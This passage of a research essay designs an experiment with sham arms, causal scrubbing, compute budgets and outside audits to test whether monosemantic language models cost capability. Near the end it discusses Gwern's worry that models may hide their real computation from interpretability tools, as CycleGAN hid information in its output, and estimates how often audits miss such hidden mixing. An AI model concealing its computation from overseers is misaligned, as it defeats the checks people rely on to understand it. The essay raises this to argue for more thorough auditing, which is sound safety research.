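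One solution is to keep the real activation wherever the explanation applies and remove it elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did this with one weight at a time. Applied to all the units at once, it would show whether the model needs activations that the explanations don't cover. But the strength of a real activation can carry information that the explanation leaves out. If a unit for music activated more strongly for jazz than for opera, this version would preserve that unexplained distinction. Researchers should run both versions, since the difference between their results shows how much the strengths matter.

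Newer methods don't necessarily solve this. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) studies systems in which one model describes a whole activation vector in words and another reconstructs the vector from the description. The reconstruction gives the vector's direction but not its length. The description covers all the units together, so an accurate reconstruction doesn't show that any individual unit has one meaning.

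### Zero, mean or resampled values

Researchers also have to choose what replaces an activation they remove. They can set it to zero, set it to its average, or resample it, which means using the unit's value from another, randomly chosen text. This choice affects L_ablated, and also L_replaced whenever some units have no explanation.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post on testing interpretations of networks, argues for resampling because replacing a unit's value with zero or its average can put the model in states it never normally reaches. Suppose a unit is always +1 or −1, equally often, and a later layer uses only its square. Resampling may flip the sign, but the square is still 1, so the loss stays the same. Replacing the unit with zero or its average, which is also 0, changes the square to 0 and may raise the loss.

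Resampling does more damage when the unit matters, because a unit for French may become active in English text, which is worse than giving no information. The higher ablated loss then makes the fraction recovered look better. Candidate and baseline should therefore get the same treatment, and the report should give the losses as well as the fraction.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's causal scrubbing uses resampling to test complete hypotheses about how a network performs a task. In one example, a network takes in three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B does the same for the second, part D combines their results, and part C doesn't matter. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both have a first number above 3, so A's activation on one should work equally well on the other. C's activation can come from any input. Causal scrubbing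 makes all the swaps the hypothesis allows, working backward from the output, and checks whether the loss stays the same.

For a unit explained as "music", researchers would replace its value on each music token with its value on another random music token, and its value on each remaining token with its value on another token that isn't about music. This doesn't require predicting how strongly the unit activates, but it discards differences in strength among music tokens, so it is a strict form of the on/off test.

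The researchers tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced. Two partial versions of their hypothesis recovered 88% and 84% of the loss, and the full version, which allowed more swaps, recovered 72%. The baseline here was the loss with randomly shuffled labels. If half the sequences were balanced, this baseline is at least 0.69 nats and the missing 28% is at least 0.19 nats, more than 600 times the model's original loss of 0.0003. In a two-layer language model, a first hypothesis about how attention heads continue repeated text recovered 35% of the loss. A revised hypothesis that allowed information to take more paths recovered 86%.

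A wrong hypothesis can still pass causal scrubbing. If two features always occur together in the test data, the method can't show which one a unit represents. It can also miss parts of the network that only reduce performance on the chosen task, such as a head that suppresses a usually helpful guess. Resampling units separately can remove interference between features that occur together, making an incomplete explanation look better than it is. This last problem matters for a test of superposition because such a test should detect interference.

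Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the post, later called the negative results its main contribution. He thought nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size, and he wrote that the results had led the team to abandon interpretability research.

### Why a working circuit doesn't explain the model

The circuits that Gao and colleagues found in weight-sparse models were sufficient and necessary, but each explains only one coding task. The whole model has to predict every token in its training text.

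A sufficient circuit may not even describe how the intact model does that one task. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) applied the same pruning method to small sparse models trained on stories. In one nonsense task, the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. About 30 nodes were enough to get this right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". Pruning had evidently assembled a circuit for a task the model had no reason to learn.

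Other circuits gave the right answer by the wrong method. In sentences of the form "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first name. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could also find the right pronoun by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. When both names had the same gender, the intact model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, but many of the circuits gave it almost none.

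Normalization contributed to the problem because removing nodes shrank the residual stream and the final LayerNorm then enlarged what was left, so a few weak nodes could determine the answer. When Drori fixed the LayerNorm's scale at its value in the intact model, the circuits had to be much larger. Researchers running a replacement test on a candidate should report results with and without this correction, since LayerNorm could likewise compensate for activations that the explanations miss.

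### Estimating the result for a complete model

Nobody appears to have replaced all the units of a complete language model with written explanations. Paulo and Belrose covered one layer of a small model, and the units they explained belonged to a network added to the model. They expected rewriting every MLP to make the model unusable.

Errors accumulate across layers. Suppose replacing any one of 12 layers raises the loss by 0.03 nats. That is a recovery of 99% in the earlier example, and it matches the loss of a model trained with about 0.79 of the compute. If the increases add, replacing all 12 layers raises the loss by 0.36 nats, which matches a model trained with about a tenth of the compute. The true total could be higher or lower. When researchers replace only some layers, later units compute their activations from faulty inputs, which can make the errors grow. Replacing every unit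 with a value predicted from the text prevents this, but the errors still accumulate in the residual stream.

The compute required is another obstacle. Paulo and Belrose needed 327 million predictions for one layer and 10,000 tokens. GPT-2 Small has 36,864 neurons and 9,216 value channels, so it would need about 460 million predictions for the same number of tokens. If an 8-billion-parameter scorer reads 200 tokens for each prediction, the total is about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, or 12 times the training compute of the 1-billion-parameter dense model in the earlier example. The query–key channels would need separate runs, with a prediction for every pair of positions. Asking the scorer about many units in one prompt would reduce the compute.

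To reduce the number of predictions needed, one can replace a random 1% of the units, measure the rise in loss, and repeat with new random subsets. For GPT-2 Small, each subset needs about 4.6 million predictions. The units have to be chosen at random because, in Paulo and Belrose's experiment, replacing the units that had the best explanation scores raised the loss less than replacing random ones did.

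Multiplying the result by 100 would still be too optimistic if the explanations share omissions. When n units have errors of equal size with a correlation of ρ, and all affect the output in the same way, their combined squared error is proportional to

n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors from replacing different units are uncorrelated, replacing ten times as many units gives ten times the error. With a correlation of just 0.001, going from 1% to 10% of the 46,080 units multiplies the error by 38, and scaling up the result from 1% subsets in proportion would give an estimate about 30 times too small for the whole model. Small subsets can also miss a meaning that several units carry, because the units left intact can still supply it. Researchers should therefore test several sizes, such as 1%, 3%, 10% and 30%, and check whether the loss rises faster than the number of units.

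Choosing units at random also makes errors less likely to cancel by luck. A commenter on Drori's post warned that a search over many nodes can find removals whose effects offset each other, and recommended random or even adversarial subsets. In the adversarial version, an algorithm looks for the single subset that raises the loss most across a whole batch of text, so it can't exploit noise in individual passages. Running this search on both the candidate and the dense baseline would show whether either model has a group of badly explained units that its average doesn't reveal.

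## Which results would count for and against matching

A candidate can fall short of a dense model because monosemantic units cost capability, or because the constraint makes the model harder to train. Comparing one candidate with one dense baseline can't separate these causes, so the experiment needs more arms. (An arm is a group of models trained in the same way, as in a medical trial.)

### Five arms

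1. The dense baseline.
2. The candidate with a weak constraint.
3. The candidate with a medium constraint.
4. The candidate with a strong constraint.
5. A sham arm, with a constraint about as severe as the strong one that doesn't push units toward a single meaning.

All five use the same text, tokenizer, compute budgets and number of tuning trials.

Comparing the three constraint strengths shows whether loss rises as units become cleaner. Researchers should plot loss against the measured share of monosemantic units, because a stronger constraint doesn't always produce cleaner units. When Gao and colleagues made activations sparser, their weight-sparse models improved at first, but past a certain point the trade-off between capability and circuit size got worse. Training on more tokens lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger, so the loss and the unit scores must come from the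 same checkpoint.

Each arm also needs several random seeds. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) measured how closely the experts in a small mixture-of-experts model specialized in particular operations of an addition task. The score averaged 0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.20 across seeds. With only one run per arm, one arm could look cleaner by chance.

### What the sham arm separates

The sham arm splits the candidate's shortfall into two parts:

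candidate loss − dense loss = (sham loss − dense loss) + (candidate loss − sham loss)

The gap between the dense model and the sham comes from the sham having less freedom and being harder to train. The gap between the sham and the candidate estimates how much monosemanticity adds to the shortfall. If the sham falls as far short of the dense model as the candidate does, there is no sign that monosemanticity caused the shortfall. If the sham matches the dense model and the candidate doesn't, monosemanticity is the more likely cause.

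The closest thing to a sham arm so far is the LayerNorm-only model that Elhage and colleagues trained for the SoLU study, but they left it out of the loss comparison.

Researchers could easily build a sham that doesn't work. Suppose they rotate the inputs to SoLU by a fixed random amount and rotate the outputs back. The original coordinates would look polysemantic, but training can cancel both rotations by adjusting the weights on either side, which leaves an ordinary SoLU model whose clean units lie along different axes. Its loss would equal the candidate's even if monosemanticity raises loss, so researchers would wrongly conclude that it doesn't.

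The table suggests a sham for each of four designs.

| Candidate | Possible sham | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| SoLU | GeLU with the extra LayerNorm | LayerNorm may make neurons cleaner by itself |
| Weight-sparse transformer | As many free values as the candidate has nonzero weights, each reused at many random positions | May be easier or harder to train |
| Single-neuron experts | The same experts, each assigned a fixed random set of words | Also removes useful routing |
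| Units trained on named concepts | Each unit trained on two unrelated concepts with the same combined frequency | Forces arbitrary pairs, while a dense model can learn useful ones |

The last two shams probably lose more than necessary, which makes monosemanticity look cheaper than it is.

For mixtures of experts, researchers could instead change how the model selects experts. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) cites a companion paper in which five routing designs were equivalent to within one point of perplexity, over 15 runs with three seeds. But single experts gave about as much control over the output with ordinary linear routers as with the new design, so the experts in linear-router models may be just as specialized. One point is also a wide margin, since at a perplexity of 20 it is 0.05 nats, the gap that corresponded to a compute multiplier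 of about 0.7 in the earlier example.

Two checks show whether a sham is usable. First, its units should score about as low on monosemanticity as the dense model's. Researchers have to measure this, because Herbst and colleagues found cleaner neurons even in ordinary mixtures of experts. Second, the sham should be about as hard to train as the candidate. To test that, researchers can train both on artificial data with fewer features than units, like the toy task of Jermyn and colleagues. A model can then give each feature its own unit without raising its loss, so if the best possible loss is known, any loss above that measures how hard the model is to train.

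The distribution of weights alone can also raise a score. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of small MLPs, checked for this by giving each neuron randomly oriented weights while preserving how much weight it gave to each group of inputs. None of 5,000 randomized versions reached the trained network's share of specialized neurons. A similar randomized baseline would be useful for every arm, though beating it is only a minimum requirement.

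### An illustrative budget

The budget below covers a thousandfold range of compute. The model sizes are for a dense model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and the other arms may do best at different sizes.

| Dense model | Training tokens | Operations per run | Runs per arm | Operations for five arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2 billion | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 50 | 3.0 × 10²⁰ |
| 320 million | 6.4 billion | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 50 | 3.0 × 10²¹ |
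| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 15 | 9.0 × 10²¹ |
| 3.2 billion | 64 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 5 | 3.0 × 10²² |

The 50 runs consist of five model sizes with nine settings each, plus five repeats of the best run. The third row has three sizes with four settings each and three repeats. The last row has three sizes, with settings extrapolated from the smaller runs, and two repeats.

The total is 4.2 × 10²² operations, a little over half of what Guide Labs used for Steerling-8B. On H100 chips running at 40% of their dense peak speed, that is about 30,000 chip-hours. Architectures that run poorly on current chips would take longer. Scoring adds little, since an 8-billion-parameter scorer would need about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations for each kind of unit, with 1,570 units from each of three runs per arm.

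Weight-sparse transformers fit this budget too, even though they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense ones. If that ratio holds, the largest sparse model would match dense models from the first two rows, so researchers could still measure its multiplier.

### Why success proves more than failure

The claim that monosemantic models must be less capable covers every possible design, so one audited monosemantic model that matches the dense baseline refutes it, at least at the tested scale. A failed candidate shows only that one design, trained in one way, fell short, and someone else may find a better design.

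*Interpretable by Construction* predicts that even a failed project would show why a sparse decomposition is harder to build into a model than to extract from one. That is realistic if the experiment can diagnose the failure. Without a sham arm or equal tuning, a poor result could have many causes.

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, calls it unsettled whether developers should encourage or inhibit monosemanticity. No finite number of failures can prove that it always costs capability, but four patterns together would be strong evidence:

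- **Loss rises with measured monosemanticity.** Cleaner versions of the same design do worse, even after subtracting the sham's shortfall.
- **Unrelated designs show the same cost.** Weight sparsity, expert routing and training on named concepts cause different training problems, so a shared penalty is unlikely to come from any one of them.
- **The cost is largest on rare features.** Poor training would probably weaken common abilities too.
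- **The cost persists with scale and tuning.** A gap that closes with a better learning rate or a wider model comes from engineering.

SoLU without the extra LayerNorm partly fits the last pattern, since its performance penalty grew with model size. But the test had no sham arm, so difficult training could also explain the penalty.

### What each outcome would show

Parity here means passing the non-inferiority tests with a compute multiplier above a minimum set in advance. "Throughout" means that every kind of unit passes, including attention channels, and that replacing all the units with single-meaning explanations barely raises the loss.

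| Where the candidate is monosemantic | Parity | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout | Monosemanticity doesn't have to reduce capability at this scale | This design is less capable, and the sham arm estimates how much of the shortfall comes from monosemanticity |
| In the MLP only | MLP neurons can have one meaning without a loss of capability, but the mixing may have moved elsewhere | Even partly monosemantic units came with a loss in this design, and a fully monosemantic version might lose more |
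| No more than the baseline | The constraint is harmless but didn't make the units cleaner, so the result shows nothing about the cost | The constraint failed on both counts, which is also no evidence about the cost |

If the intervals are too wide to establish either parity or a shortfall, the experiment is inconclusive and belongs in neither column.

The top row may stay empty for some time. Leo Gao, lead author of the weight-sparse study, writes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post giving his personal views, that every existing interpretability technique scores exactly zero on the strongest metrics available. Researchers should therefore publish pass rates for each kind of unit as well as the row their result falls in.

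### An invented example

Suppose a candidate constrains its MLPs, and the five arms give these results at 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. All the numbers are invented except the dense loss, which comes from the earlier scaling formula.

| Arm | Loss | Compute multiplier | Neurons that pass | Attention channels that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.530 | 1 | 35% | 20% |
| Weak constraint | 2.535 | 0.96 | 55% | 20% |
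| Medium constraint | 2.545 | 0.89 | 75% | 18% |
| Strong constraint | 2.580 | 0.68 | 92% | 12% |
| Sham | 2.560 | 0.79 | 38% | 20% |

The strong candidate trails the dense model by 0.050 nats and the sham by 0.020. If each arm has three runs with a standard deviation of 0.003, the 95% interval for the gap between the candidate and the sham is about 0.013 to 0.027, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Less freedom and harder training reduce the multiplier to 0.79, and monosemanticity lowers it another 14%, to 0.68. Without the sham, we would have attributed the whole shortfall to monosemanticity.

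The share of attention channels that pass also fell from 20% to 12%, which suggests that some mixing moved into those channels. The result belongs in the table's middle row, under "shortfall". A model that was monosemantic throughout would probably lose more than 0.020 nats.

Suppose that at 3.2 billion parameters the sham trails the dense model by 0.010 nats and the candidate trails the sham by 0.020. Training difficulty would then matter less than at smaller scale, while the compute lost to monosemanticity would rise from 14% to 20%. If the candidate also needs four times as many examples as the dense model to learn a rare task, and the sham doesn't, three of the four patterns are at least partly present. The missing pattern is an unrelated design that falls short by the same amount. The weak and medium versions would also need their own shams before their smaller gaps could count as evidence.

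### Whether parity in small models carries over to large ones

The most obvious objection to a positive result is that it comes from small models. SoLU's advantage in neuron ratings shrank at 64 layers, which Elhage and colleagues cite as a reason to test such ideas on frontier models. *Interpretable by Construction* trains only models with fewer than a billion parameters and treats scaling as unproven until the design works at 8 billion or more. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) likewise says its findings don't guarantee that the approach will extend to more capable systems.

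Guide Labs is more confident about its concept layer, which it expects to shrink from 4% of the parameters in an 8-billion-parameter model to less than 1% at frontier scale. But adding a layer near the output may require much less overhead than giving every neuron one meaning.

Despite this objection, parity at 3 billion parameters would refute the claim that monosemantic models of that size have to be worse than dense ones. The evidence it gives about larger models would depend on how the multiplier changes across the four budgets.

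### When the choice of unit decides the result

Whether a mixture of experts looks monosemantic depends on whether the unit measured is an expert or a neuron. *RouterInterp* (2026) used sparse autoencoder features to predict when each expert is active, then grouped each expert's 20 best features by meaning. The features fell into nearly as many unrelated groups as random assignment would produce, so whole experts are highly polysemantic by this measure. But Herbst and colleagues found that single neurons inside experts often track one concept.

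*Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) proposes a third unit, the path a token takes through the experts of successive layers. It argues that each routing decision is too coarse to express a fine distinction, but that a path can be specific even when the experts along it are not. Paths may be useful for understanding these models, but they make a monosemanticity test easy to pass, because there are so many that a path can be specific to one topic even if every expert on it handles dozens. OLMoE, for example, has 64 experts in each of 16 layers, which allows about 8 × 10²⁸ paths even counting only one expert per layer.

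A mixture-of-experts model could therefore fall in the bottom row of the outcome table if the unit is an expert, and in a higher row if the unit is a neuron or a path. Changing the definition of "one meaning" can also change its row. Publishing results for other units and definitions alongside the main result would show whether the conclusion depends on these choices.

### How much lost capability is acceptable

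Some researchers question whether matching is the right bar. Elhage and colleagues think a minor loss in performance may be worth accepting, but they argue that capability has to matter, because otherwise anyone could solve the problem by replacing a neural network with a linear regression, which is easy to interpret but performs badly. The largest language models already cost millions of dollars to train in 2022, and an architecture with a substantial performance penalty would require companies to spend millions more for the same performance. Elhage and colleagues call this a "tough sell", even with dramatic gains in interpretability.

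In the invented example, a multiplier of 0.68 means 47% more compute for the same loss, while the medium constraint needs about 12% more. Going from the dense model to the medium version raises loss by about 0.004 nats for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of neurons that pass. Going from medium to strong raises it by about 0.02 nats for the same increase. A company might reasonably accept the first tradeoff but not the second.

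Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, suspects that demanding both interpretability and full performance is dangerous. In a comment on *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, he asks whether interpretability lowers performance unless models do the real work where researchers can't see it. He compares this to CycleGAN, an image-conversion model that learned to hide information in its output. He also applies the argument to researchers, who keep the methods that seem to make models interpretable with almost no loss of performance. Some of those methods may survive only because they are too weak to detect what the models hide.

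Gwern's comment gives a reason to audit a surprising tie thoroughly, though it doesn't establish that monosemanticity lowers performance. Suppose that of every ten designs that match a dense model, one has truly monosemantic units and nine have units whose mixing is hidden. If the audit misses 20% of the hidden cases, only 36% of the designs that pass are truly monosemantic. If it misses 2%, the share rises to 85%. Testers can estimate the miss rate by planting artificially merged units among the real ones, though mixing that training has hidden may be harder to find.

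Gao and colleagues reject the bar for a different reason. They don't expect weight-sparse models ever to reach frontier capability, and propose building a series of small interpretable models, up to the level of GPT-3, to study. If sparse and dense models share circuit patterns, researchers would know what to look for in larger systems. There is some evidence of such shared patterns, since the losses of their sparse and dense models on individual tokens correlate about as strongly as those of dense models trained with different seeds. Gao and colleagues also suggest training a sparse model to mirror a dense one on a narrow but important kind of behavior, such as deception.

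In his personal post, Gao sets a nearer goal of building an interpretable model at the level of GPT-1. Researchers could learn from it how to build an interpretable GPT-2. He acknowledges that randomly chosen neurons in the current sparse models are generally much harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits. One commenter doubts that full understanding is possible even in principle, because a model contains too much detail about the world for a person to rule out hidden structure everywhere.

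A low compute multiplier is tolerable for this kind of research if the units are clean and discoveries in the small model also hold in dense ones. Gao's case is therefore a good reason to build monosemantic models that can't compete with dense ones, but it doesn't settle whether monosemantic models can match them. Researchers should report the compute multiplier separately from any judgment about whether it is acceptable.

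### Registration, released weights and an outside auditor

With this many choices, a research team could find a favorable result without being dishonest. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a conference abstract that evidently describes the weight study by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, reports that 17–35% of weights in sparse models are interpretable on new text, against 5–9% in dense ones. Under the stricter test, sparse models still score higher than dense ones, but their headline figure is only about half as high.

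Before the main training runs begin, the team should therefore publish the following:

- the unit, the definition of one meaning and the pass mark
- the compute budgets and the number of tuning trials for each arm
- the sham's design and the checks it has to pass
- the non-inferiority margins and the minimum compute multiplier
- the rule that assigns a result to a cell of the outcome table

Gao and colleagues ran their experiments with slightly different settings at different times, and warn that this makes numbers in different plots hard to compare. They also kept a bug in their sparsity schedule because fixing it made the models slightly worse. They disclosed both choices, which are sensible in exploratory research, but a confirmatory test should settle such choices during a pilot.

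Gao and colleagues also released the weights and pruned circuits of their sparse models, which let Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim test one of the models with a new method. A team claiming parity should release every arm, including the sham and the failed versions, along with intermediate checkpoints and the training text.

The auditor should come from outside the team. Blind rating, as in the SoLU study, prevents favoritism but can't correct flaws in a test the builders designed. An outside auditor would draw the sample of units, choose a scorer the builders had never used, and look for hidden mixing in the parts of the model the builders left unconstrained. The builders should hand over the final weights before they learn which passages and units the auditor will use. The auditor should receive a fee regardless of the result, plus a bonus for any hidden meaning that a second team can confirm,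 to give them a reason to keep looking after the standard checks have passed.
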